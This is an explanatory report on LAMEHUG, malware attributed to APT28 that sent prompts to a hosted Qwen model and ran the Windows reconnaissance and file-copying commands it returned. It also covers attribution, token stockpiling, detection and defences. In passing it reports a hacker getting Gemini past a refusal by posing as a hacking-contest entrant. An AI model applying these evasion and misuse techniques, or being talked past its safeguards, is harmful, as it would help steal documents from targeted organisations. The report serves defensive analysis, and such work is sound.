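# LAMEHUG (PROMPTSTEAL): the APT28 malware that asked a language model for its commands

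## What was found in Ukraine in July 2025, and who was behind it?

LAMEHUG is malware that was found in July 2025 in emails to Ukrainian government bodies. Once a recipient opened it, the program sent written requests over the internet to an AI system and ran the Windows commands it received in reply. Its purpose was to collect documents and send them to the attackers. Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, named the malware and linked it with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence.

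### Background

LAMEHUG arrived through fairly ordinary phishing, in which the sender uses a false identity to get the recipient to open a file or hand over a password. Phishing long predates modern AI, but the program's use of a language model to generate its commands after it arrived was new.

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that produces text or code in reply to a written request, or prompt. Most people use one through a chat window, but a program can also use one through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software use another's service over a network. With each request, the program sends an access token, a secret string of characters that works much like a password and identifies the account to the company running the service. Anyone who obtains the token can make requests in the account holder's name.

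LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba built for programming tasks. The malware reached it through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Qwen is open-weight, meaning that Alibaba has published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, so no single company controls who uses it.

APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a capable group that pursues its targets over months or years, usually for a government. Organisations that track hackers choose their own names for each group, so APT28 is also known as Fancy Bear, Forest Blizzard and Sofacy. CERT-UA calls it UAC-0001, and Google calls it FROZENLAKE. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in an April 2026 advisory, *APT28 exploit routers to enable DNS hijacking operations*,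 that the group is "almost certainly" Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* dates APT28's activity to at least 2004. The group became widely known in 2016, when investigators linked it to the hacking of the Democratic National Committee before the US presidential election. It has targeted Ukraine throughout the full-scale war. Ukraine's National Cybersecurity Coordination Center (NCSCC) traced one series of attacks to March 2022, when the group began exploiting a then-unpatched flaw in Microsoft Outlook. The victims included gas pipeline operators, makers of radar systems and organisations connected with NATO and the foreign ministry.

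APT28 remained active after LAMEHUG. In April 2026 the FBI, joined by agencies from fifteen other countries, reported in *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (2026) that the group had changed the settings of home and small-office routers around the world to intercept passwords and emails. By then, US authorities had disrupted a network of those routers. Six months later, Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Defense contractors in two NATO allies hacked in recent Russia-linked campaign* that the security company Symantec had found the group in the networks of a naval shipbuilder, a maker of military aircraft engines and a police agency. The group got into the shipbuilder's network through a Word document attached to an email.

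### The emails

On 10 July 2025, according to The Hacker News, CERT-UA received reports of suspicious emails circulating among Ukraine's executive authorities. The sender posed as a ministry representative, using a real account that the attackers had taken over. *Analyzing LAMEHUG* (Simonovich, 2025), written for the security firm Cato Networks, reports that the account was on meta.ua, a public Ukrainian webmail service, and that the attackers sent the emails through a commercial VPN, which hides where a connection comes from. The webmail address was a possible warning sign, since the emails claimed to come from a ministry.

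The attachment was a compressed archive named "Додаток.pdf.zip" ("Attachment.pdf.zip"). It contained a similarly named program with the extension ".pif", an old Windows file type. Windows runs these files when a user double-clicks them and normally hides their extension. The attackers had written the program in Python and packaged it with PyInstaller, which bundles a script with everything it needs to run on machines without Python installed. Opening the file also displayed a PDF, which Simonovich found was a decoy to occupy the victim while the malware ran.

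Behind the decoy, the program gathered basic information about the computer (its hardware, running processes, services and network connections) and searched the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders for Microsoft Office, PDF and text files, according to CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), the Ukrainian government's English-language statement. It then sent what it had collected to servers the attackers controlled. The alert text quoted in Paganini's *LameHug* (2025) shows that, depending on the version, the program sent the files either by SFTP, a standard method for encrypted file transfer, or by HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser makes when someone submits a web form.

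The attackers received the stolen data on legitimate websites they had broken into. One upload page was on a site whose address suggests home classes. Hijacked sites are useful to attackers because an established website is less likely to be on a blocklist, and its registration details lead investigators to an innocent owner.

CERT-UA also found other versions of the program, but accounts differ on where. The Hacker News reports that the emailed archive contained three variants. The government's statement mentions only the .pif file there, and the Odessa Journal's *New cyberattacks by Russian intelligence services on Ukrainian defense sector government agencies* quotes a press-service statement that at least two more versions came to light during the investigation. The official account is more reliable and also more plausible, because two of the extra files Simonovich lists posed as AI image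 generators, one of them advertised as "uncensored", and a ministry would be unlikely to send those round. The attackers may have intended them for different victims or a different route of delivery, but CERT-UA has not said how they were to be delivered.

CERT-UA published its alert, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), on 17 July, one week after the first reports. The English statement followed on 28 July. Both headlines give the target as the security and defence sector, but according to the English text the emails went to "executive bodies", meaning ministries and other agencies of the executive branch. The two descriptions are compatible, since a defence ministry is an executive body and civilian ministries in a country at war hold many papers about defence. But CERT-UA has never named the recipients, so the claim that LAMEHUG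 hit Ukraine's defence sector rests only on its description of the campaign's target. The public record supports only the claim that someone sent the malware to Ukrainian government bodies.

### The attribution to APT28

CERT-UA "assesses with moderate confidence" that the activity is linked to APT28. Its statement does not define that grade. US intelligence agencies use "moderate confidence" to mean that the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated well enough for a higher grade. The grade describes the quality of the evidence and does not translate into a percentage. The NCSC's judgement that APT28 is "almost certainly" Unit 26165 of the GRU is a statement of probability, and on the British government's scale the phrase means about 95 per cent or more. The public case that APT28 is Unit 26165 is therefore considerably firmer than the public case that LAMEHUG belongs to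 APT28, and attributing the malware to the GRU depends on both.

CERT-UA appears to set its level of confidence case by case rather than use the same wording for every incident it suspects is Russian. It is part of Ukraine's State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection (SSSCIP). SSSCIP's *Russian Cyber Operations*, a review of the first half of 2025, attributes most of a series of webmail attacks to APT28 "with varying levels of confidence".

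CERT-UA did not explain why it attributed the malware to APT28. Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) notes this omission, and the English statement gives no reason either. The published details fit APT28, whose interest in Ukrainian government documents is well established, but they would fit other groups too. SSSCIP's review names APT28 and two others among the groups that most often hide behind legitimate online services, as LAMEHUG did with Hugging Face. It ties one of the other two to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Hackers also commonly use hijacked mailboxes and web servers.

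One published detail counts slightly against the attribution to APT28. Simonovich observes that the code is basic and lacks the evasion techniques one expects from the group. He takes this as a sign that APT28 was trying out a new idea in Ukraine, which is reasonable if one already accepts CERT-UA's attribution, as he does. Otherwise, the crude code would be a reason to wonder whether a less skilled group wrote the program. CERT-UA may well have had stronger evidence than what has been published, such as server records or overlaps with earlier APT28 operations. Agencies often withhold such material to avoid showing adversaries how they track them, but without it outsiders have to trust CERT-UA's judgement.

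In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) went further, stating without a confidence level that APT28 used the malware against Ukraine. Like CERT-UA, Google gives no reasons for the attribution. The report describes the case as the first time the group had observed malware querying a language model in live operations.

The dates suggest that Google's attribution to APT28 may be independent of CERT-UA's. Google writes that it identified APT28 using the malware in June, several weeks before the emails that CERT-UA heard about on 10 July. The dates are compatible because CERT-UA's marks when it received reports about a particular batch of emails, while Google's marks when it first saw APT28 using the malware. If Google had made the connection to APT28 by June, it cannot have copied it from CERT-UA's later alert. The June date would also mean that the malware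 was in use against Ukraine before the July campaign, although Google describes no earlier attack.

Google's sentence dates from November, more than three months after CERT-UA made its attribution public, and Google does not separate what it knew in June from what it concluded later. Google did more than repeat the Ukrainian alert, since it tracks the malware under its own name and analysed newer samples, so its agreement is some evidence for the attribution. But although Google is well placed to judge, it does not explain its reasoning or state a confidence level, and that omission should not be mistaken for high confidence.

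Later reports that repeat the attribution to APT28 add very little to it. Simonovich reports CERT-UA's attribution and offers none of his own. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, lists APT28 as the malware's user on the strength of earlier publications. Dozens of articles say that APT28 was responsible, but they rely on two organisations that have looked at the question, CERT-UA and Google. Together, the two organisations' assessments indicate that APT28 was probably behind the campaign.

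### Victims and outcome

Nobody has published how many computers LAMEHUG infected, or whether any belonged to a government body. Resilience Media's *Ukraine warns of AI-powered malware targeting the defence sector* (2025) noted in August that CERT-UA had not specified which agencies the attackers targeted, whether the model's commands worked, or whether the attackers reached any sensitive data. The official wording describes only what the program was "designed" to do, and the press-service account in the Odessa Journal says only that the group "attempted" to steal information. Simonovich reproduces a sequence of commands that CERT-UA recorded from the model, so the model evidently answered at least once, but this could have happened on either a victim's computer or an investigator's test machine.

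SSSCIP's *Cyber Threats*, the service's review of July to December 2025, does not mention LAMEHUG. It counts 2,909 cyber incidents in those six months, none of them critical and five of high severity, and reports that infections fell even though attackers distributed slightly more malware than before. If the count includes the LAMEHUG emails, SSSCIP did not class them as a critical incident. The figures cannot show more than that, partly because the cyber units of Ukraine's armed forces handle many incidents in the security and defence sector themselves. The review warns that this makes its statistics for that sector misleading.

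The same review does discuss APT28, but the campaign it highlights looks quite different from LAMEHUG's, which depended on an ordinary phishing email. Attackers phoned Ukrainian service members and defence-industry employees from Ukrainian mobile numbers, spoke fluent Ukrainian, and showed that they knew something about the person or the organisation. They sent a malicious spreadsheet through a messaging app only after doing this. SSSCIP attributes the change to ordinary phishing emails becoming less effective as people grew more wary of them.

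The group may not have given up LAMEHUG. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported new samples of the malware with obfuscation, which makes code harder to analyse, and a different way of communicating with the attackers' servers. Google did not date the samples or say whether anyone had used them against a new target.

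## How did the malware use a language model?

LAMEHUG relied on the language model for only one job, turning two English prompts into Windows commands. The rest of the program was conventional.

### One infection, step by step

An infection began when the recipient opened the file. The program then started a second thread, a task that runs alongside the rest of a program. *From Prompt to Payload*, an analysis of the code by the security-monitoring software company Splunk, shows that this thread stole data while the main part of the program distracted the victim. In the version that CERT-UA found in the July emails, the main part extracted a PDF stored inside the program, saved it to disk and opened it. Splunk found that the PDF's contents were aimed at a government agency, so an official who saw it would have had little reason to suspect anything.

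The versions that posed as AI image generators did generate images. The victim typed a description, and the program fetched a picture through Hugging Face from an image model called Flux. Simonovich also found a ready-made request for an erotic picture in the code, which he considers part of the lure. Meanwhile, the second thread sent separate requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

The address in the code shows that Hugging Face forwarded those requests to Hyperbolic, an inference provider (a company that runs models on its own computers and answers requests sent through an API). LAMEHUG did not need to contact Alibaba.

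LAMEHUG passed the model's text reply straight to the Windows command interpreter, which runs typed commands. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes the replies as "blindly executed" because the program did not check them first. Splunk adds that they ran with administrator-level privileges. This is doubtful as a general statement, because a program opened from an email normally has only the rights of the person who opened it, and those are enough to read system details or copy that person's documents.

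The commands saved their results in a text file and copied the victim's documents into the same folder. The malware's author had put this folder in ProgramData, a directory that Windows hides by default. LAMEHUG then uploaded the folder's contents to the attackers.

### Two prompts and 21 commands

In its first prompt, the malware requested commands to create the folder, gather information about the computer and its hardware, processes, services, networks and Windows domain, and add each result to the text file. A Windows domain is a group of computers and user accounts that an organisation manages centrally, using a directory called Active Directory. In its second prompt, the malware requested commands to copy office, PDF and text documents from the Documents, Downloads and Desktop folders and their subfolders.

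Both prompts specified a one-line answer so that the program could run it in one go. The first ended with "Return only commands, without markdown", and the second with almost the same words. Models of this kind tend to surround code with explanations and formatting marks, which Windows would have tried to run as commands.

The sequence that CERT-UA recorded is a reply to the first prompt, with 21 commands on a single line:

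| Subject | Commands | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Folder | 1 | Create the place where the results will go |
| System and hardware | 6 | Report the Windows configuration, the computer's make and model, and its processor, memory, disks and network adapters |
| Running software | 2 | List the active processes and services |
| Network | 1 | Report the full network configuration |
| User and workstation | 3 | Identify the user's account, its groups and the workstation's network settings |
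| Windows domain | 8 | Look up the user and computer in the directory, then list groups, organisational units, sites, subnets, servers and domains |

Nearly all of these are standard queries that a system administrator might run to make an inventory or find a fault. The domain queries would probably have interested an intruder most. Two concern the victim's account and computer, but the other six describe the organisation's wider network, including its servers and how it groups its users. Those details would help someone planning to break into more machines, although neither prompt told LAMEHUG to spread.

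The model joined the commands so that each would run only if the one before it had succeeded. If the folder already existed, perhaps because the victim had opened the file twice, the first command would fail and Windows would skip the other twenty. Letting the line continue after a failure would have been a better way to collect as much as possible. The domain queries came last, so in the common case of a computer that did not belong to a domain, the malware could still have collected everything else.

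Splunk's researchers intercepted replies to both prompts. The first reply used the same Windows utilities as the line CERT-UA recorded, and the second used xcopy, a Windows tool for copying files in bulk. The model seems to have answered the same request similarly on different occasions, as one would expect for a routine task.

Neither prompt included a request for passwords, although some descriptions of the malware suggest otherwise. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a page of detection rules for LAMEHUG, lists "credential harvesting" among the purposes of the generated commands, and the introduction to the company's code walk-through makes a similar claim. The rest of the walk-through describes only two tasks, collecting system information and copying documents. The 21 commands return account names and group memberships but no passwords. The attackers could still have obtained passwords by accident,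 for example if a victim kept a list in a text file on the desktop.

### The variants

The image generators and the emailed PDF version ran the same basic routine but stored their prompts and sent stolen files differently, according to *What Is LameHug?*, Li and Moutos's analysis for the security company ThreatLocker. The image-generator version stored its prompts as readable text and uploaded files by SFTP, using a username and password in the code. The PDF version stored its prompts in base64, which rewrites text as letters, digits and a few symbols. It uploaded files by web request to a page on a hijacked site and contained no login for the attackers' server.

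Anyone can decode Base64 in seconds without a key, so it hides the prompts only from a person or scanner looking for readable English in the file. *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, in which the cloud-security company Wiz compares several attacks, states that LAMEHUG sent the prompts to the model still encoded. Li and Moutos describe the encoding only as a way of storing the prompts. Sending them encoded would have gained the attackers little, because the connection to Hugging Face was already encrypted, and it would have made the model more likely to misread the request.

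Li and Moutos call the PDF version the newer of the two. It encodes the prompts and replaces SFTP with a web upload. In November, Google reported new samples of PROMPTSTEAL, its name for LAMEHUG, with obfuscation and a changed server method. Google describes PROMPTSTEAL as a program disguised as an image generator. An analyst who had started with the image generator version would have seen the PDF version as a new sample with the same two changes. Google's new samples may therefore include the version CERT-UA had already found in July. If so, they would be weaker evidence that APT28 kept developing the malware after the campaign became public.

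Google gives too little detail to settle this. More copies exist than analysts first listed. Li and Moutos give digital fingerprints for sixteen files, including all four that Simonovich published in July, but they do not date the other twelve.

### The access tokens

Simonovich puts the number of Hugging Face access tokens that LAMEHUG used at about 270.

In *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, published by the security company Intezer, Fishbein (2026) notes that Splunk reported no embedded credentials and considers it an open question whether LAMEHUG contained a Hugging Face token or registered for one while running. But Splunk's walk-through does not discuss Hugging Face tokens, so it is not evidence that the malware contained none.

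Simonovich's count is much better supported. It comes from an analysis of the malware samples and fits what other researchers have found in similar programs. In *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, a talk on research at the security company SentinelOne, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro identify hard-coded keys as a common weakness of malware that relies on language models and name LAMEHUG as a notable case. Registering for a token at run time would also have required code to open an account, and no published analysis describes such code.

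Google thinks the tokens were probably stolen, but it does not give its reasons. In late 2023, The Decoder's *Lasso Security investigation uncovers major HuggingFace API token exposure* reported that the security company Lasso had found more than 1,500 exposed tokens, some of them belonging to Meta. The attackers could instead have opened the accounts themselves. Fishbein notes that a free account requires only a disposable email address. Theft seems more likely, because gathering exposed tokens is less work than opening hundreds of accounts and any investigation would lead first to the tokens' owners.

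Rate limits alone don't seem to explain the need for 270 tokens. Hugging Face limits how many requests a free account can make in each five-minute period, so spreading the traffic over many accounts would have helped if many victims had opened the file at once. But each infection needed only two replies from Qwen, plus any pictures the victim requested.

A better explanation is that the attackers expected most of the tokens to stop working. Fishbein and a colleague extracted 647 keys for various AI services from files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and found that about 99.5 per cent, including all the Hugging Face keys, did not work. At that rate, a stock of 270 would contain one or two usable tokens. The comparison is rough, since many of the files were old and the attackers could have tested their tokens before sending the emails. But a recipient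 might not open an attachment for days, and the attackers could not replace a token in a file they had already sent. Paganini (2025) points out in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* that malware with built-in keys is fragile because it depends on nobody revoking them, but with a large stock of tokens, the attack could continue after one was cancelled.

### What the model decided

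The language model supplied only the wording of the malware's commands. CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) describes the prompts as "statically entered text", meaning that the malware's author had fixed them in advance. The author had also fixed which folders to search, where to gather the results, how to upload them and the order of these steps.

The prompts still left some details to the model, and these affected what the attackers received. The first prompt did not mention the user, but the recorded reply included commands to identify the user's account and the groups it belonged to. The second prompt requested "different office" documents without listing file types, so the formats depended on the model's reply. If that reply had omitted the older Word format, for instance, LAMEHUG would have left those files behind.

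The model made these choices with no information about the victim's computer. LAMEHUG sent it the same two prompts from every machine and never sent it the results. Some of the domain queries referred to the user and computer, but only through placeholders. Windows replaced these with the real names when it ran the line, so the recorded line could have run unchanged on other machines.

For this reason, Splunk's description of LAMEHUG as malware that adapts its behaviour in real time is misleading. Wiz points out that generated code can differ from one run to the next, but in LAMEHUG any difference came from the model's variability, not from information about the target. AI coding agents read the error message when a command fails and try something else, but LAMEHUG did not pass error messages back to the model, so the model could not correct its mistakes.

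The attackers did not converse with the malware either. Li and Moutos contrast LAMEHUG with malware that fetches further instructions from its operators' server. To request anything different from the model, the attackers would have had to build a new version of the program and get someone to open it. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here*, a news report on Google's findings, mistakenly states that PROMPTSTEAL "lets hackers interact with it using prompts". The confusion may come from Google's remark that the program guides "the user" through a series of prompts. That user is the victim, who is typing descriptions of pictures into the fake image generator.

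## Did asking a model for commands help the attackers?

The attackers could have done without the model. Wiz points out that they could have generated the commands beforehand on their own machines and put them in the program. The 21 commands that CERT-UA recorded would have fitted in a few lines of text. Eight of them rely on dsquery, a directory tool that ordinary office versions of Windows do not include by default, so those eight would probably have returned nothing on many victims' computers. The attackers could have found this problem by testing the commands first.

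Requesting the commands at run time also made the attackers' theft depend on an outside company's service. The usual explanation for this choice is that it made the malware harder to detect. Recorded Future's *Emerging AI Threats* goes further, stating that the model enabled LAMEHUG to evade defences and adapt to its target in real time. LAMEHUG could not adapt, because the model received no information about the target, but the claim about evasion is more plausible.

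### Hiding the commands

Many antivirus products rely on signature detection, which recognises malware by known strings or patterns in its file. A scanner looking for a suspicious chain of Windows commands would not find one in LAMEHUG's file, because the program gets its commands from the model only after it has started. Simonovich concludes that signature detection fails against it.

Signatures can still detect malware like LAMEHUG, because they can match any fixed text, and LAMEHUG contained plenty, including its prompts, the model's name and the addresses of the attackers' servers. Encoding the prompts in Base64 does not prevent a match, because the same prompt always gives the same string. PyInstaller compresses the scripts it bundles, so a scanner would have to unpack the file first, but that would also be true if the commands were hard-coded. Signatures are also of little use against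 malware that nobody has analysed yet, so a newly written program with built-in commands would have had the same advantage when the July emails went out.

The model's wording can also vary between runs, so a detection rule based on one infection might miss another. Wiz suggests this as one possible reason attackers might call AI from inside their malware. The recorded variation with LAMEHUG was small, and the prompts specified the folder and the name of the text file, so defenders could look for those two details whatever else the model wrote.

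Behavioural monitoring tracks what programs do on a computer, so it doesn't matter whether the commands were in the file. Splunk lists 14 detection rules for LAMEHUG. Twelve detect queries about the computer, its users or the Windows domain, one detects bulk copying of documents, and one detects connections to Hugging Face. The rules for commands are broad enough to still match if the wording changes. One matches any use of the Windows query tool wmic that mentions the processor.

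Such broad rules also catch innocent activity. Splunk acknowledges that administrators use some of the same commands, and it classes 11 of the 14 rules as "anomaly" rules, which flag unusual but not necessarily malicious activity. An analyst might reasonably ignore one such alert, but about twenty queries in quick succession from a program that arrived by email would be much harder to dismiss. A fixed list of commands would have set off the same alerts, so the model neither helped nor hurt the attackers here.

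*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, concludes more generally that AI does not help malware evade detection. Unit 42 collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and found that only 12 had reached computers running the company's software, which detected all of them. This is weak evidence about LAMEHUG because the records from those computers end in June 2025, before the emails that CERT-UA reported, and Unit 42 does not describe any of the 12 as querying a model at run time. Seven were versions of a ransomware program that its author had probably written with AI help. Palo Alto Networks also sells the software it credits with the detections.

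### Hiding in ordinary traffic

A better argument that the model helped LAMEHUG evade detection is that the commands came from a well-known AI service. As more organisations use such services, a connection to one is less likely to attract attention. Other attackers seem to have had the same idea. *What We Do In The Shadow (AI)* (Gilvarg, 2025) describes a remote-control program that communicated with its operators through a web address resembling those of AI chat services. The address apparently had no model behind it and served only as camouflage.

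The program's messages lacked standard parts of a request, such as the model's name and an access token, so Gilvarg could tell them from genuine ones. That check would not have exposed LAMEHUG, which sent genuine requests to a real service.

Checking which program made the connection is more useful. Splunk considers this kind of traffic abnormal in most businesses. A data scientist's tools might contact Hugging Face's API, but a ministry's office software has little reason to, and an email attachment should not. However, the version of this check in Splunk's walk-through covers only five programs, including Python and the Windows command interpreter. LAMEHUG ran under its own file name with Python bundled inside it, so this rule would probably have missed it. A rule covering every program except approved ones would have caught it.

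An organisation could also block the service. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) makes this point about an earlier experimental keylogger (a program that records what someone types) that got some of its code from ChatGPT while running. An ordinary network filter could have stopped the keylogger because it depended on a remote API. If a ministry had blocked Hugging Face, LAMEHUG would have received no commands and copied no documents. With built-in commands, it could have collected the documents without contacting any server.

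The AI service also did not disguise the theft itself. LAMEHUG sent the stolen files directly to servers the attackers controlled, and that traffic would have looked the same without a model.

### A trial or a cheap tool?

Some researchers think APT28 was only trying out the technique. One is Gianpaolo Russo, an engineer at MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. In August 2025, he called the operation "fairly primitive" and described it as a pilot, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*. He said it had no "intelligent control" because its human operators had scripted the whole process and left only low-level tasks to the model.

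Russo's team had already built a nearly identical prototype in its lab before CERT-UA's alert appeared. The team had been developing ways to measure how well AI systems could carry out cyberattacks since spring 2024. Its prototype suggests that any competent team could have built LAMEHUG.

Russo was wrong, however, to say that anyone scanning the file would find no "exfil logic", or code for sending out stolen data. He reasoned that the model produced the malicious code on demand, but Simonovich had published the file's code for both SFTP and web uploads about two weeks earlier. MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue run by Russo's employer, now lists both methods. Joyce (2025) makes a related mistake in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools*, a summary of Google's findings, by stating that the prompt requested commands to exfiltrate data, which neither prompt did. The distinction matters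 for detection because the built-in upload code relies on a fixed server address, which is one of the easiest things for an analyst to find and block.

Simonovich also considers LAMEHUG a proof of concept, a working trial built to show that a technique is possible. He gives five reasons:

- The code is simple by APT28's standards.
- The program makes no attempt to hide its use of an AI service.
- The attackers took few precautions, using easily identifiable prompts and a legitimate service.
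- Russia has often tested its cyber capabilities in Ukraine.
- The different versions, with different ways of sending out files, suggest experimentation.

The first three are all signs that the attackers put little effort into concealment, and a low-effort tool built for real use would show the same signs. The second is slightly overstated, since Simonovich himself says the malware encoded its prompts to obscure their purpose. Russian military intelligence would want documents from Ukrainian ministries during a war whether or not it had a new technique to test. The different versions may have been experiments, but they could also have been different lures for different victims.

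LAMEHUG doesn't look much like the proofs of concept in Unit 42's collection either. Many of those targeted the machine they ran on or addresses on a private network, and kept detailed logs that a real attacker would have switched off. LAMEHUG had upload servers on the internet, real recipients and a decoy aimed at a government agency. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* puts it on the third of five levels of maturity, above prototypes, more because APT28 had made AI part of an actual attack than because the program was clever.

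The best evidence that LAMEHUG was a trial is that the model was unnecessary. Attackers who wanted only the documents could have used a fixed list of commands, so they may have included the model to see whether it would work. Wiz also suspects that novelty was the main attraction in these early cases. But the attackers may also have believed that the model would help them avoid detection. Even if LAMEHUG was a trial, it could steal real documents.

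### A new way to find and disable malware

The design also gave defenders something new to look for. Malware that queries a commercial AI service needs a prompt and usually a key, and its author normally puts both in the file. AI companies' keys have recognisable formats. OpenAI's, for instance, include a fixed string that identifies the company. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro hunted for such malware by searching a year's worth of files on VirusTotal with YARA rules, which pick out files that contain particular patterns. The search found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

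Most of these files were harmless. According to Cybersecurity News' *LLM-enabled MalTerminal Malware GPT-4*, they came largely from developers' mistakes, so the researchers focused on files with several keys. Malware may carry spare keys, and LAMEHUG, with about 270 tokens, would have been an extreme example.

Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro also searched programs for text that looked like prompts and used a language model to judge whether each was malicious. This led them to MalTerminal, a previously unknown program that used GPT-4 to generate ransomware or remote-access code. Paganini reports that they also found tools for tracking down people, testing network security and inserting flaws into software, but no evidence that anyone had used MalTerminal in a real attack. It is unclear how many programs this method misses, and attackers can defeat a simple text search by encoding or encrypting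 their keys and prompts.

The tokens created a second weakness that malware with built-in commands does not have. If all the tokens were cancelled, LAMEHUG would still show the victim a decoy but would have no commands to run. Fishbein suspects that AI companies search VirusTotal for their own keys and automatically cancel any they find, which would help explain why so few of the keys in Fishbein's search worked. If Hugging Face runs such searches and they can detect tokens inside a packaged program, one suspicious recipient who uploaded the attachment to VirusTotal could have disabled every copy of it.

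### Who could have stopped it?

Alibaba, which made the model, had the least control. It did not receive LAMEHUG's requests, so its only option would have been to train the model to refuse them. This would have been difficult because the prompts look like routine administration. Someone might send the first to inventory an office's computers and the second to back up files. Neither prompt mentions a victim or asks the model to send the files anywhere.

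Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a similar problem with Gemini, Google's model, although the hacker in that case needed a cover story and LAMEHUG did not. Gemini refused the hacker's request, then helped when the hacker tried again while posing as a contestant in a hacking competition. Google notes that the questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant.

Refusals stop some attacks. Wiz names them as one reason that AI-generated code failed in several incidents in 2025, including a campaign whose prompts told AI tools to search for files linked to cryptocurrency wallets. But a model strict enough to refuse LAMEHUG's prompts would also refuse a lot of legitimate work. Hugging Face had a similar problem after hackers broke into its systems in 2026. The safeguards on leading AI models blocked the company's attempts to analyse the attack, and it turned to the Chinese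 model GLM, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

Hugging Face was in a better position than Alibaba to stop LAMEHUG, because it could look at accounts as well as prompts. Identical requests for an inventory from dozens of unrelated accounts would be suspicious, even though a single request is unremarkable. Wiz thinks the AI services probably had logs they could have investigated, and that they could have cut the attackers off if the campaigns had continued. SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack* reports that Hugging Face cancelled tokens after an earlier break-in that may have exposed some of its users' secrets. If only a few people opened the LAMEHUG attachment, though, there may have been too few requests for anyone to notice a pattern.

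Hyperbolic, which ran the model, could have blocked requests that contained the exact prompts. But the requests reached it through Hugging Face, so it may not have known which account each one came from. If the attackers stole the tokens, as Google thinks likely, each owner could have cancelled their own, but the rest would have kept working.

Neither Hugging Face nor Alibaba appears to have publicly commented on LAMEHUG or announced any action against it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists both as developers in its entry on the malware. This means that the attackers used their technology, not that either company was involved.

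Google announced countermeasures, but they may not have been aimed at LAMEHUG. Joyce writes that the company disabled "assets" associated with the hackers and improved Gemini's ability to refuse such requests. In Google's full report, almost the same wording appears after the description of PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that used Gemini, but not after that of LAMEHUG. Changes to Gemini could not have affected LAMEHUG, which used Qwen.

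This is part of Google's wider concern about open-weight models. Billy Leonard of Google Threat Intelligence Group told Axios that the company can add safeguards to Gemini, but that hackers who download an open model may be able to weaken that model's safeguards. Google also cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computers or close the accounts of people who misuse it. Joyce acknowledges there are "no direct mitigations" to prevent attackers from developing their own AI tools.

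In the LAMEHUG campaign, however, the attackers used a hosted copy of Qwen through Hugging Face accounts, which the company could have closed. If it had, Qwen's published weights would have mattered more, because the attackers could have built a new version of the malware that used another host or their own server. With their own server, they would not have needed Hugging Face tokens, but their requests would have been more likely to attract attention than requests to a well-known AI service.

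## Was it the first of its kind, and what came after?

Some earlier malware also queried language models, but LAMEHUG is the first such malware documented in attacks on real targets. By late 2026, some attackers had moved on to AI agents, which choose each step based on the result of the last.

### Three claims to be first

Calling LAMEHUG "the first" could mean that it was the first such program written, the first publicly described, or the first used in a real attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group made only the last claim, and only about what it had seen, calling APT28's use of the malware "our first observation of malware querying an LLM deployed in live operations". That would still be true if Google had missed earlier attacks, or if someone had written a similar program earlier and nobody had used it.

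MITRE ATT&CK's April 2026 entry makes a much broader claim, describing LAMEHUG as "the first known malware to integrate artificial intelligence" directly into its attack. The sentence also mentions models hosted on Hugging Face, so MITRE may have meant only that LAMEHUG was the first to use that platform. Most readers will take it as a claim about AI malware in general, and that claim is wrong.

BlackMamba, an experimental keylogger that got code from ChatGPT, is more than two years older than LAMEHUG. If a researcher's demonstration counts as malware, LAMEHUG was therefore not the first such program written or publicly described. Dark Reading's *AI-Powered 'BlackMamba' Keylogging Attack Evades Modern EDR Security* (2023) described BlackMamba on 8 March 2023. The security company HYAS built it as a harmless-looking program that requested keylogging code from OpenAI's API each time it ran.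 Jeff Sims of HYAS explains in eSecurity Planet's *BlackMamba PoC Malware Uses AI to Avoid Detection* that the malicious part stayed in memory and differed on every run.

MalTerminal, which used GPT-4 to generate ransomware or remote-access code, is also older than LAMEHUG. It contains the address of an OpenAI service that the company marked for retirement in early November 2023. The SentinelOne researchers who found it therefore think it dates from before then, which would probably make it the earliest LLM-enabled malware yet found, according to The Hacker News (2025). BlackMamba seems to be older still, since Dark Reading's article about it appeared six days before OpenAI released GPT-4, the model MalTerminal used.

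MalTerminal could easily be a demonstration, though SentinelOne may have meant to exclude those. It prompts whoever runs it to choose between "ransomware" and "reverse shell" (a program that gives someone remote control of a computer), which would make little sense on a victim's machine. SentinelOne also found a companion tool that uses a GPT model to check whether a file is malicious and writes a report on it. Recorded Future concludes from features like these that MalTerminal was almost certainly "non-hostile experimentation".

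SentinelOne presented MalTerminal in September 2025, two months after CERT-UA's alert. LAMEHUG is therefore arguably the first publicly documented malware of this kind from real attackers, though others had written similar programs earlier.

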